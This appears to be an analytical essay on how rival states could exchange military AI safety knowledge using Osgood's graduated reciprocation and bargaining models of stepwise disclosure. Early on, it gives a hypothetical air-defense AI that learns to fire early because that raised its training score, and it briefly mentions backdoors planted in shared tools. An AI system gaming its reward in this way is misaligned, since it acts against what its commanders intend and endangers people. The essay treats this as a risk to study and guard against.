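# Graduated reciprocation and the order of disclosure when rivals exchange AI safety knowledge

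## Why rivals might exchange AI safety knowledge, and what makes it hard

Two states that compete in military artificial intelligence (AI) have opposed interests in most of what their systems do, but they may both want each side's systems to obey that side's own commanders. If one state knows more than the other about how to ensure this, an exchange of AI safety knowledge could make both safer. Graduated reciprocation (GRIT) is one method they might use. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed it during the Cold War to lower tension through small, announced, unilateral steps that invite a matching step without requiring one. Whether such steps suit the exchange of knowledge depends on what knowledge the states could share and why they might hesitate.

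### How one side's faulty AI endangers the other

Researchers call an AI system aligned, roughly, when it acts as its users or designers intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the word this way in *Against racing to AGI*, a philosophical case against hurrying to build AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. So a military system is unaligned with its state when it does something its commanders did not want. This definition does not require the commanders' aims to be good, so a system aligned with an aggressive government reliably carries out that government's aggression.

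Suppose engineers train an air-defense system in simulated battles and score it on how few aircraft its own side loses. The system may learn to fire early because doing so raised its score. If it does the same on a real border, it could shoot down a reconnaissance plane that any officer would have let pass. The neighboring state would know that a missile had killed its crew, but it would have no access to the training runs. An apology would prove little, since a government that had fired on purpose would also call it an accident.

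Bad advice from an AI could also start a war. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, describe an AI adviser that analyses intelligence data, wrongly reports that an attack is imminent and recommends striking first, starting a war that would not otherwise have occurred. They note that American and Soviet early-warning systems repeatedly gave false alarms. AI adds speed and scale, which may leave people no time to intervene. If both sides automate their analysis, the two systems could also set each other off, much as stock-trading programs have produced sudden waves of selling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that shorter decision times weaken the usual remedies, such as hotline calls. These scenarios are hypothetical, and nobody has yet traced a war to such a failure.

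If they are plausible, though, a state has a selfish reason to care how well its rival controls its AI systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists several motives that have led rivals to cooperate on strategic technology, and two apply here. Some risks are beyond any single state's power to manage, and a leading state may give something away because doing so serves its own interest. The paper's example of the second motive is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a direct parallel with AI, where Washington may again want to make a competitor safer for the sake of its own safety.

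### What could change hands

Rivals can cooperate without disclosing anything to each other. In November 2024, for example, the United States and China agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a promise each can keep by itself. But a side that discloses safety knowledge to its rival cannot take it back, so what it discloses matters a good deal.

Rivals usually give away the least when they share concepts, such as a description of a way systems fail, a list of precautions to take before deployment, or a common definition of an "AI incident," which Bucknall and colleagues suggest as a basis for monitoring incidents across borders. Much of this is writing down what both sides already know.

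Test methods are procedures and software for finding out how a system behaves. Britain's AI Safety Institute and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation have each built a general testing platform, and an international network of safety institutes used both in a pilot exercise. Such a platform probably reveals little about anyone's weapons. Other test methods reveal more, because a tester has to get a system to perform at its best to find out how much harm it could do. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" markedly improved their results on many tasks, which is as useful to anyone who wants a stronger system as it is to a tester.

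Test results are one kind of safety evidence, which here means the results, analyses and records that bear on whether a particular system is safe. If one side disclosed that its targeting system misreads its radar in heavy rain, its rival would be reassured that it looks for such faults, but would also learn when to attack.

Training methods change the system itself. The best-known alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers then train the model toward the kind they prefer. Few governments would show even an ally the details of deployed systems, which include the weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which amount to the model itself), the sensors a system relies on, and the conditions under which it may fire. The list runs only roughly from least to most sensitive, because a vague account of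 a training method may give away less than a precise test.

### Three difficulties

One obstacle is free-riding, where one side takes what its rival shares and gives nothing back. If State A sends a test method in January expecting something comparable by spring, and State B uses the method but sends nothing, A's only direct response is to withhold its next disclosure. Stafford and Trager (2022) analyze a related bargain in a draft paper, *The IAEA Solution*, in which the leader in a technology race shares discoveries and the laggard in return stays out of the most dangerous part of the race. In their setting, a single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Installments fail too, because the leader has no reason to keep paying once it is far enough ahead, and the laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Sharing knowledge can work because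 it keeps the laggard able to resume the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain. The bargain can hold even when neither side can perfectly observe the other's compliance.

This result is somewhat encouraging, but it comes from a model, and one in which knowledge is traded for restraint. Two states swapping safety knowledge would trade knowledge for knowledge. The threat to stop sending also works only while the sender still has something the other side wants.

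A disclosure may do damage even when the other side reciprocates in full. One risk is capability uplift, the amount by which a disclosure makes the recipient's AI more powerful or more useful in war, as distinct from safer. The standard example is RLHF, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as a safety technique that also improves a model's performance. In the military case, a general who keeps a drone swarm in its hangar because it sometimes ignores orders will send it out once it reliably obeys. Disclosure can also expose the sender's weaknesses. A joint study of how AI might attack a country's power grid, for instance, may require that country to explain where its grid is weak.

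Finally, the recipient may never adopt what it receives, meaning that it may not keep using a technique in the systems the technique was meant for. For example, a defense ministry might run a rival's test suite on a civilian chatbot but not on its air-defense program, because the tests would delay deployment by half a year. Delay is hardest to accept for a side that thinks it is losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who lagged were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, though this was a stylized game with no national security at stake. Suspicion also discourages adoption. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could plant a backdoor, a hidden means of access or control, in jointly built tools, and a prudent ministry would consider this before installing a rival's software near its missiles. Finding out whether the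 rival uses a technique is a separate and hard problem for the sender.

### Which game the two sides are playing

How much a state stands to lose from these difficulties determines what kind of problem the two sides face. Let *b* be the value to a state of receiving a disclosure. Let *k* be the sender's net loss from making one, which is its loss through capability uplift and exposure minus its gain from facing a safer rival. Let *m* be an extra gain that each side gets only if both disclose. Common test methods could produce this gain by letting each side interpret the other's results.

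In the table below, *b* is 3 and *k* is 2. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| | B discloses | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | 1, 1 if *m* = 0 (prisoner's dilemma); 4, 4 if *m* = 3 (coordination problem) | −2, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

When *m* = 0, the exchange is a prisoner's dilemma. If B discloses, A gets 3 by withholding and 1 by disclosing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −2 by disclosing. Withholding is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both withhold and get 0, although each would get 1 if both disclosed.

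If *m* rises to 3, one cell changes. A now does better by disclosing (4) than by withholding (3) if B discloses, but should still withhold if B withholds. Mutual disclosure and mutual withholding are now both stable outcomes, and the obstacle is doubt about what the other side will do. A government willing to reciprocate may withhold for years because it cannot be sure that its rival would reciprocate too.

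More generally, the exchange is a prisoner's dilemma when *k* is between *m* and *b* + *m*, and a coordination problem when *k* is between zero and *m*. If *k* is negative, the sender gains from disclosing whatever the rival does, so it needs no bargain. If *k* exceeds *b* + *m*, even an honest exchange leaves both sides worse off than silence.

The sender gains from a safer rival only if the rival uses the technique. Suppose a disclosure harms the sender by 3 through uplift and exposure, and the rival's adoption is worth 4 to the sender. If adoption is certain, *k* is 3 − 4 = −1 and the sender should disclose. If the chance of adoption is one in four, *k* is 3 − 1 = 2, the value in the table, so doubt about adoption is enough to create a dilemma.

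Analysts disagree about which game describes AI competition, and most of them have considered racing rather than disclosure. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a geopolitical safety prisoner's dilemma, in which states give up checking their systems to preserve their relative capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the same dilemma but lower two of the payoffs, that of a race both sides run, because of the shared risks, and that of racing alone, because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. Racing alone then has exactly the same payoff as mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With their numbers, however, racing is still never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races, so their argument depends heavily on their further claim that a state's own restraint makes its rival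 less likely to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. Two governments that estimate the risk differently may thus believe that they are in different games.

### Doubts about making a rival's AI safer

The argument so far assumes that the sender benefits when a rival's AI becomes safer, which some would dispute. Stafford and colleagues point to risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks as each one becomes less dangerous. Suppose a state keeps a new weapon in storage because deploying it would carry a 10 percent chance of a disaster that harms both sides. If a shared technique cuts that chance to 4 percent and the state therefore deploys the weapon, sharing the technique has raised the risk to both sides from zero to 4 percent.

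If the state had been ready to deploy at 10 percent, the same technique would have cut the risk by more than half. This is why, in their model, an improvement in safety is more likely to lower the total risk between hostile competitors than between states on moderate terms. Hostile competitors are more willing to deploy dangerous technology anyway. The objection is therefore weakest for the most hostile rivals, though they will also find an exchange hardest to arrange.

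A blunter doubt about exchange comes from the view that the leading powers are racing for decisive superiority. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct that view, the winner is whoever successfully controls the most powerful AI while competitors do not, and a racing state should try to slow its competitors down. Anyone who believes this has to regard alignment techniques as a competitive advantage, and a rival's inability to trust its own systems as a welcome delay. The position is coherent, but it assumes that the rival will leave unreliable systems unused or that the harm from their failures will stay within its borders. A government under pressure may deploy such systems anyway and fail to contain the harm. RAND, more moderately, accepts that safer Chinese AI could serve American interests, but considers it safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management protocols or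 incident reporting.

These doubts do not apply equally to every disclosure. Sharing a definition of an incident gives a rival almost no uplift, while sharing a method that makes drone swarms obedient may give so much that nothing received in return would justify it. Stepwise exchange is useful only between those extremes, where a disclosure would leave the sender worse off if unreciprocated but both sides better off if matched. A small first step limits the sender's loss if the rival does not reciprocate.

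## Osgood's method, and what changes when the concession is knowledge

Osgood designed GRIT for a rivalry in weapons. He set out an early version in *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960), developed it in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, and restated its rules in the 1980s. A government could undo most of the concessions he had in mind, such as leaving a foreign base. But it cannot take back an alignment technique, whether a training method or a test, after handing it over, so several of his rules work differently when the concession is knowledge.

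### The spiral Osgood wanted to reverse

In an arms race, each side arms because the other has, then treats the other's response as proof that it was right to arm. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which Osgood described this pattern to Tocsin, a Harvard peace group. He thought the same reflex offered a way out, since governments that promptly copy each other's hostile moves might also copy a peaceful one. As an example, he cited a Soviet concession earlier that year over an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane. Osgood said that after President Kennedy repeated that American U-2 spy flights had ended, newspaper editorials portrayed both countries in a markedly different way.

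Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, traced the spiral to habits of thought that he considered universal. People find consistent ideas easier to process, so if they see their own side as good, they conclude that the other side must be bad. A government therefore accepts its own troops near a rival's border but is outraged by the rival's troops near its own. Stress makes people fall back on habitual responses, so frightened officials are less likely to find a new solution just when they most need one. People also avoid unpleasant thoughts, and they respond more to immediate, concrete rewards, such as an arms contract, than to remote ones, such as a lower risk of nuclear war.

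Osgood extrapolated a long way from his evidence to the decisions of governments. His evidence that people prefer consistency included findings that they produce "tall and strong" faster than "tall but weak." Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, a broadly sympathetic critique from 1965, doubted that a highly rational policy would work on officials who behave irrationally under stress. He also thought that initiatives might frighten workers whose jobs depended on military production, and that the Cold War was more a conflict of national interests than of wills.

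The importance of this last objection depends on the payoffs. Osgood's diagnosis fits well if exchanging safety knowledge is a coordination problem. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, a better opinion of the other side will not stop a rival from taking without giving, unless the rival also expects to lose later disclosures.

### The ten rules

Four of the ten rules in Osgood's 1983 essay protect the side making the concession. It must keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack, and enough conventional forces to answer a smaller attack at its own level. Osgood was not asking one side to disarm, since he saw the deterrent as what allowed a government to take limited risks. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Thomas Schelling had described a similar shift in arms-control thinking, toward accepting deterrence and trying to improve it. The initiating government should also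 vary its steps across fields and regions, to avoid weakening itself too much in any one place and to give the rival more ways to respond. It should take larger risks only as the rival reciprocates. If the rival does not, it continues with steps of about the same size.

Three more rules concern how to draw a reply. The government declares a general policy of reducing tension and keeps to it, because Osgood believed that threats and promises destroy each other's credibility. It announces each step in advance, so that the step does not cause alarm and the rival knows how to interpret it. It then invites a response without specifying one. An exact demand would imply a threat, and Osgood thought that nothing conciliates an opponent as much as its own choice to reciprocate. Horowitz was stricter and counted an initiative as genuine only if no demand for a matching step came before or after it.

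The last three rules are about credibility. The government carries out each announced step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. It keeps taking steps for a considerable period even if the rival doesn't respond, which Osgood compared to pounding steadily on a nail. It also chooses steps that are hard to misread and easy to check.

None of the ten rules deals separately with a rival that exploits a concession. Together, the rules on graded military response and persistence suggest that the initiator would push back as far as the rival has encroached, then return to the plan. For example, if a rival moved tanks into an area the initiator had just left, the initiator would send its own tanks back but still go ahead with next month's cultural exchange.

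Osgood's rules changed over the years. One rule in the 1962 book, quoted in a 1987 Clinton St. Quarterly article, was that a rival should be unable to predict a step's field, place or timing before its announcement. The 1983 list omits this rule. According to the nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood, a 1980 version emphasized protecting the initiator if the other side defects much more than the original did.

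### Tit for tat and the negotiated swap

Tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move, resembles GRIT but copes badly with mistakes. Suppose A and B both play tit for tat and each sends the other a test method every quarter. In the third quarter, a ministry delays B's disclosure. A withholds in the fourth quarter because it received nothing in the third, while B discloses because A did. In the fifth quarter A discloses and B withholds, and they keep alternating until one of them breaks the pattern. If A follows GRIT instead, both sides disclose in the fourth quarter and the delay has no further effect.

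The conflict scholars Bartos and Wehr use the Sicilian vendetta as an example of a conflict that cannot end until somebody takes the first step toward reconciliation. Their version of tit for tat therefore adds an occasional unilateral de-escalation. Two states that have withheld safety knowledge from each other for years are in a similar position, because if each copies the other's last move, both will keep withholding.

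A sender that persists loses more than one playing tit for tat when its rival never reciprocates. If the sender loses 2 with each disclosure, as in the earlier table, it loses 2 under tit for tat, which stops after the first round, and 10 if it persists for five rounds. Osgood's remedy was to keep the steps small. If the sender loses only 0.2 with each disclosure, it loses 1 over five rounds. This assumes that the sender can divide what it knows into pieces that small.

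In a negotiated swap, the two sides agree on terms and hand over their concessions together. Neither has to go first, which is a considerable advantage when a concession is irreversible. But each side has a reason to wait for the other to offer more, and Osgood wanted unilateral initiatives to break that stalemate. He called GRIT "more like courtship than marriage," in a passage quoted by Clinton St. Quarterly, with each side leading or following in turn. The two methods are compatible, because a few small initiatives may help restart stalled negotiations.

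### Retaliation when a concession cannot be withdrawn

No published work appears to apply GRIT to AI safety knowledge, although some comes close. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists sharing safety and security research as a possible way to reduce racing between nations, and suggests reviewing historical confidence-building measures for their relevance to AI. Freeman's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* (2025) rates unilateral steps that each country could take by their cost, including steps on military AI. Applying Osgood's rules to an alignment technique therefore requires inference.

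Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), describes Osgood's steps as small and reversible enough not to endanger the side taking them, but large enough to convince the rival that something has really changed. If the rival does not respond, the government can reverse them without major loss. Suppose government A is considering whether to give its rival B a procedure for finding the conditions under which a military drone ignores an order to return. A cannot take the procedure back once B's engineers understand it, even if the two governments later quarrel.

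Suppose A loses *c* for every month a concession lasts. If A withdraws a missile battery and redeploys it after *n* months, A has lost *cn*. If A discloses a technique, the loss continues until the technique is obsolete after *D* months, so A loses *cD* however soon it discovers that B is not reciprocating. If *c* is 1, *n* is 3 and *D* is 24, A loses 3 by withdrawing the battery and 24 by disclosing the technique. A should therefore judge a disclosure by the total loss over the technique's useful life. *D* may be short in a field that moves quickly, although a technique that will soon be obsolete is also worth less to B.

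Within the exchange, A can punish B only by withholding further disclosures. It can delay the next one or make it smaller, which allows a somewhat graded response, but it cannot take back what B has already learned. A could retaliate elsewhere, perhaps with tariffs, but this would mix threats with promises, which Osgood warned against. A's nuclear weapons would not help, because nobody would believe a threat to use them over a test procedure.

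Stopping also hurts A, because withholding the next technique leaves B's systems less safe than they could be. The more A needs B's systems to be safe, the less reason B has to believe that A will stop. This weakness is specific to safety knowledge. A government that sends its tanks back to a border, by contrast, usually improves its own position.

A can keep some leverage if part of what it gives is continuing help. Documents rarely convey all of the tacit knowledge behind a technique, which people pass on by working together. If B needs visits from A's engineers, or a revised procedure each time it changes its drones, A can stop providing them. Similarly, Osgood suggested in 1961 that the American early-warning system be made to work in both directions, and a government could presumably switch off the part that serves its rival.

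### How the other rules fare

Persisting without a response leads to much larger losses when the concessions are disclosures. Using the same numbers, suppose A takes one step a month for three months and then gives up. If it can reverse all three steps at the end of the third month, it loses 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. If the steps are disclosures, it loses 3 × 24 = 72. B may also combine the pieces into something more useful than A foresaw. Each unanswered disclosure also leaves A with less to withhold, and withholding was its only sanction. A government that wants to persist should probably decide beforehand how much it is willing to lose in total.

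Raising the risk only as the rival reciprocates is still sensible, but it protects A less than it might seem to. Bidgood cites an objection by the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler that nothing in GRIT ensures a partner will stay trustworthy as rising stakes increase the temptation to cheat. B could return several trivial favors to obtain one valuable training method, and then stop. In an arms dispute, A might reverse that last large concession, but here B would keep the method. Formal bargaining models give a more exact account of how quickly the steps can safely grow.

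Osgood wanted a government to settle any questions about a step's risks before announcing it, and then to keep its word. The review beforehand matters more for a disclosure than for a troop withdrawal, where A could keep its promise and correct a mistake later. If A's engineers learn after announcing a disclosure that the procedure also shows how to disable A's drones, A must either break its promise or reveal how to disable them.

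The announcement itself may reveal something. If A says it will share a way to find drones that ignore recall orders, B learns that the fault exists and is worth looking for. A could instead announce "a test method for uncrewed aircraft," which reveals less but is less likely to impress anyone.

Osgood also wanted announcements to be public, so that world opinion would press the rival to respond. But outsiders cannot judge a technical file they have not seen, and if A publishes the file, other governments, companies and armed groups can all read it. If A publishes its next paper too, B could read it without giving anything back. If A sends the file to B privately, A can still exclude B from later disclosures, but B may pass the file to an ally without A finding out. The choice depends on the content. Circulating a common definition of an AI incident widely is probably useful, but publishing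 the drone procedure would tell attackers what to look for. A can publicly announce that it has shared a file while keeping the file private.

Varying the kind of step makes it easier for B to find something to give back, but it protects A less when the concession is knowledge than when it is weapons. Removing missiles from Europe does not weaken a government's submarines, whereas disclosing a general training method may improve every system that B trains. Several disclosures in apparently separate fields could also strengthen the same weapon.

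A would break the rule on keeping the capacity to retaliate if it revealed how its early-warning or nuclear command systems fail, even though it gave up no missiles. When the concession is safety knowledge, the rule therefore becomes a ban on disclosures about those systems.

A consistent general policy is harder to achieve. Osgood wanted a complete and clearly signaled change of policy, but a state that shares alignment techniques will probably go on competing in AI. Freeman notes that bipartisan majorities in Congress have kept American export controls on AI in place. If Osgood was right about mixed signals, a rival under export controls will suspect any technique shared by the country imposing them. A government could declare more narrowly that it will compete on AI capabilities but help its rival keep AI systems under control. This would at least be honest, though it falls well short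 of the complete change Osgood wanted.

Finally, B can easily check whether A's procedure finds faults by running it on its own drones, which gives better evidence than a promise. But B cannot easily tell whether A is holding back a better procedure, and A cannot see whether B keeps using the one it received. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States might show restraint with powerful AI, lists verifying claims about AI systems as an unsolved technical problem.

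### When one side knows more

Osgood's rules are ambiguous about what counts as an adequate reply, though this matters little when both sides have similar arsenals. He accepted reciprocation "in any form" with the same conciliatory intent, yet he allowed larger steps only after replies "of appropriate magnitude." Each superpower had bombers and troops, so observers could at least argue about whether two concessions were roughly equal. But if A knows far more than B about controlling AI systems, B may have no technique to offer that A lacks.

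B could send something else, such as records of its own drone accidents. Suppose A loses 2 by sharing its procedure and B gains 3, while B loses 2 by sharing its records, because they expose weaknesses, and A gains 1. Each side gives up the same amount, but A receives a third as much as B. The sender's loss is the better measure of B's intentions, because a costly signal is an act that a side with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. But A cannot observe that loss directly. B might send records of faults it has already fixed, and A would have trouble telling the difference.

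Freeman rates seeking an agreement on military uses of AI as a high-cost step for the United States, partly because of the political risk of seeming soft on China. She rates seeking and joining talks on guidelines for military AI as a low-cost step for China. These are one analyst's judgments, and the two steps are not identical, but the ratings suggest that a response that seems to match may be much easier for one government than for the other.

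Knowledge is also hard to value before it is shared. B cannot tell what A's procedure is worth until B has seen it, and by then B no longer needs to give anything in return. A does not know whether B already has something similar. B may prefer to leave this unclear, because showing obvious interest in the procedure would reveal a gap in its own methods.

Freeman observes that the stronger party typically moves first. In an exchange of safety knowledge, that would usually be the side that knows more, which has more to offer and probably more to lose. That side need not wait for a technique of equal value in return. B could instead let A's engineers watch its drone tests. A would see B give up some secrecy and would get some evidence that B was using the procedure. Under Osgood's rules, A could mention that it would welcome such a visit but could not make it a condition.

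## What bargaining models say about the size of each step

Osgood advised governments to begin with small steps and enlarge them as the rival responded, but he offered no way to calculate how small the first steps should be or how fast they should grow. Economists have worked since the 1950s on the closely related problem of how two parties can complete an exchange that no court will enforce. Some of their models assume that neither party can take back what it has given, which is also true of a disclosure, and these models give fairly exact step sizes.

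### Dividing a bargain into parts

Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), imagined two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Once one has paid, the other is tempted to keep his money, and because both foresee this, neither pays. Schelling proposed splitting the million into many small contributions. Each person then risks only one contribution at a time and has a reason to keep paying, since stopping would end the other's payments too.

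Schelling also recommended practicing on minor bargains before attempting a major one. These let each side show that it understands the long-term value of good faith. They also make it less awkward to propose a deal. A government that proposes one may look eager, which weakens its position, but a proposal that follows a run of small deals signals less eagerness.

Later economists asked how well this works when people cannot take back what they have contributed. In *Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991), two partners take turns contributing to a project until it is finished. Without a binding contract, they may fail to complete projects that would benefit them both. By contrast, *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (Marx and Matthews, 2000) shows that contributors who see only the total contributed in each round can essentially finish the project if they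 are patient, want similar things and have many rounds ahead of them.

*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) contains the closest model to an exchange of disclosures. Two players each choose a level of cooperation in every period, and neither can ever lower its level. Irreversibility helps cooperation because a player cannot cheat by undoing what it has already done. But it also leaves refusing further increases as the only punishment, so the players cannot move to full cooperation at once.

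### A worked example

This example uses the simplest version of the Lockwood and Thomas model, with invented numbers. Two states each hold a fixed stock of 100 units of safety knowledge that the other lacks, and they disclose simultaneously once a month. Each unit disclosed lowers the sender's payoff by *c* = 2 and raises the recipient's by *b* = 3, as in the earlier payoff table. Each state values next month's payoffs at *d* = 0.9 times this month's, because the exchange might break down before then or the knowledge might go stale. If either state withholds, the exchange ends for good.

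If both states disclosed everything in the first month, each would gain 100. But a state that withheld while the other disclosed would gain 300, so both would withhold.

Now let each step be *r* times as large as the one before. A state that is about to send a step of size *x* can save *cx* by withholding, but it then loses the rival's next step, which is worth *b* × *rx* and carries a weight of *d*. Honesty pays if the loss is at least as large as the saving:

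*d* × *r* ≥ *c*/*b*

Comparing total gains from this step onward gives the same condition. A state that stays honest throughout gains (*b* − *c*)*x*/(1 − *dr*), while one that cheats now gains *bx* and nothing afterwards.

With these numbers, *r* must be at least 0.74. The steps must add up to 100 units, so the first can be no larger than 100 × (1 − *r*), or about 26 units. The next three are about 19, 14 and 11 units, and after ten steps each side has disclosed about 95 percent of its stock. Going slowly reduces each state's gain to about 78, compared with 100 from an immediate honest exchange.

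A faster exchange would fail because a state would gain more by cheating than by staying honest. If *r* were 0.5, the first step would be 50 units, and a state could gain 150 by cheating on it but only about 91 by staying honest. If *r* were 0.9, honesty would gain a state comfortably more than cheating, but a third of the knowledge would still be undisclosed after ten steps. Lockwood and Thomas prove that the fastest path satisfying the condition is the best one for two identical players. They also prove that if *d* is no greater than *c*/*b*, no exchange takes place, however small the steps are.

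The steps in this example shrink, whereas Osgood recommended steps that grow. They shrink because each side's leverage is what it has yet to disclose, and it has the most of that at the start. Growing steps make more sense when a government is unsure what its rival wants, but here both sides know that the other will cooperate whenever that is in its interest.

How often the states disclose matters as much as how much they disclose. If a month's delay reduces a gain to 0.9 of its value, three months reduce it to about 0.73. With quarterly steps, *r* would have to be at least 0.91 and the first step could be only about 9 percent of the stock. With steps every four months, *d* would fall to 0.66, just below *c*/*b*, and the exchange would collapse. Frequent small steps are therefore better in principle, but each state needs time to check that the other's last disclosure was genuine before it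 sends its next one, which limits how short the interval can be.

The example also assumes that a state loses the same amount from each unit it discloses. A state would more likely share its least sensitive knowledge first and lose more with each further unit. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which losses rise in this way and *d* is 0.8. Full cooperation would be at level 1, but the players begin at 0.4 and move gradually toward 0.8. They never go further, because near the top another joint step brings almost no net gain, while withholding still avoids a considerable loss. Some disclosures that would benefit both sides therefore never happen, even between honest partners.

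A sender can take larger steps if it can later withdraw part of what it gives. In an earlier version of their paper, Lockwood and Thomas allowed players to reverse part of their cooperation. This makes cheating more profitable and punishment more severe, and when players can reverse only a little, the effect on punishment is stronger. A sender that supplements its documents with visits from engineers, whom it can recall, can therefore take a somewhat larger step than one that sends documents alone.

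### Why a known last step can unravel the exchange

Suppose the two states instead agree to ten equal monthly disclosures. In the tenth month, neither can gain a later disclosure by making its own, so both withhold. Knowing this, neither has a reason to disclose in the ninth month, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so neither discloses anything. Lockwood and Thomas note that a joint project with a fixed number of rounds unravels in the same way, unless completing it brings some extra benefit.

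The shrinking steps in the worked example avoid this, because each is 74 percent of the one before and the stock never quite runs out. Real knowledge doesn't divide so finely. By the twelfth step, each side would be sending less than one unit. If a unit is a single test procedure, sending half of it may be pointless, in which case the exchange does have a last piece.

A modest penalty from outside the exchange can solve this. If the last piece is one unit, a state avoids a loss of 2 by withholding it. If a state caught cheating at any point also loses 2 elsewhere, perhaps through embarrassment or a cancelled meeting, it has no reason to withhold the last piece. With steps shrinking by a factor of 0.74, every earlier step holds as well. The penalty is small compared with the nearly 200 that each side loses in total through its own disclosures. The calculation assumes that outsiders can tell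 who cheated.

A reward for finishing would also work. Marx and Matthews allow for a bonus that contributors receive only when the project is complete. A shared test suite might provide such a bonus if the two countries' results become comparable only once both have supplied every part. If comparability is worth at least 2 to each state, each will send the last unit as long as it expects the other to do the same.

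Samejima (2020), in *Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step*, considers partners who can promise in advance to make the final payment once it would complete the project. He points out that this promise also benefits the partner who makes it. A government might similarly give its last disclosure to a neutral party at the start, though it would have to choose that disclosure long before the exchange reached that step.

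The simplest precaution is to avoid announcing an end to the exchange. Rivals can also keep adding material to exchange, since researchers keep finding new failures and tests. Schelling gave similar advice about East and West, warning that if they settled every minor dispute, they might be unable even to open talks on the "ultimate issue."

### How confidence in adoption changes the steps

The calculation so far leaves out any benefit to the sender when the rival uses the disclosed knowledge. Let *e* be the safety benefit to the sender if the rival adopts a unit of knowledge, and let *a* be the probability that it does. The sender's net loss from disclosing a unit falls from *c* to *c* − *ae*, and the condition for honesty becomes *d* × *r* ≥ (*c* − *ae*)/*b*. The table keeps *b* = 3, *c* = 2 and *d* = 0.9 and sets *e* = 1.5.

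| Chance of adoption (*a*) | Net cost per unit | Smallest workable *r* | Largest first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.74 | 26% of the stock |
| 0.4 | 1.40 | 0.52 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 76% |

A state has less reason to free-ride when it is confident that its rival will use the safety knowledge it shares, because it then gains less by withholding. Withholding a test procedure leaves the rival's drones less reliable, and this matters more when the rival would probably have used the procedure. Both sides need this confidence because each is tempted to cheat. A recipient can therefore expect larger disclosures if it shows the sender that it uses what it receives, which gives it a selfish reason to do so.

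This matters most when one side knows more. In the earlier example, A's procedure costs A 2 and is worth 3 to B, while B's accident records cost B 2 and are worth only 1 to A. No rate of exchange benefits both, because A would need more than two units of records for each unit of its procedure, and B would lose by giving more than one and a half. But if A also expects a safety benefit of 1.35 from each unit it shares, as in the bottom row of the table, its net cost falls to 0.65. The two can then trade one for one, with steps shrinking by a factor of 0.74. Lockwood and Thomas consider only identical players and call this assumption "somewhat restrictive," so this extension to unequal players is only a rough guide.

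When *ae* is greater than *c*, the discloser gains even if the rival never reciprocates. This condition never holds with the table's numbers, because *c* is 2 and even certain adoption is worth only 1.5. It does hold with the earlier numbers, a harm of 3 and an adoption benefit of 4, if the chance of adoption is above three in four.

A state can credibly threaten to stop disclosing only while each unanswered disclosure leaves it worse off. Once it benefits from disclosing even without a reply, the threat is empty, and the rival will answer only if its own disclosures also benefit it without a reply. A state that cares a lot about its rival's safety may have to accept that it is sharing knowledge without getting any in return, which can still be a sensible policy.

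### When a government doesn't know what its rival wants

The worked example assumes more trust than is warranted in most rivalries. A real government must allow for a rival that would cheat at the first good opportunity, however much that rival would gain from honesty in the long run.

The economist Joel Watson studied this problem in two papers, *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002). Each of two partners knows whether it wants a lasting relationship, but not whether the other does. They can set the stakes low at first and raise them over time. Watson showed that partners who want to cooperate can succeed if they start small enough, even if each thinks the other is probably an opportunist. If the stakes then rise slowly, an opportunist does better by cheating early than by waiting, so it reveals itself while it can do little damage. Hua and Watson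 (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, extended this approach to partners with a continuous range of motives, which is closer to the case of governments that are hostile to different degrees.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a state with peaceful aims can convince a rival of them by sending a costly signal. A very small opening step does not qualify, since a hostile state would also take it in the hope of gaining something larger.

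Another example shows how the two arguments conflict. Suppose a peaceful state loses 2 for each unit it discloses, but a hostile one loses 4 because it expects to fight, and so suffers more from making its enemy's weapons dependable or exposing faults in its own. As before, a unit is worth 3 to the recipient and the next step has a weight of 0.9. The hostile state could disclose honestly in the first step to gain trust, then accept its rival's disclosure in the second and send nothing back. If the first step is one unit and the second is ten, it loses 4 to gain 27, so honest disclosure in the first step is no evidence that a state is peaceful.

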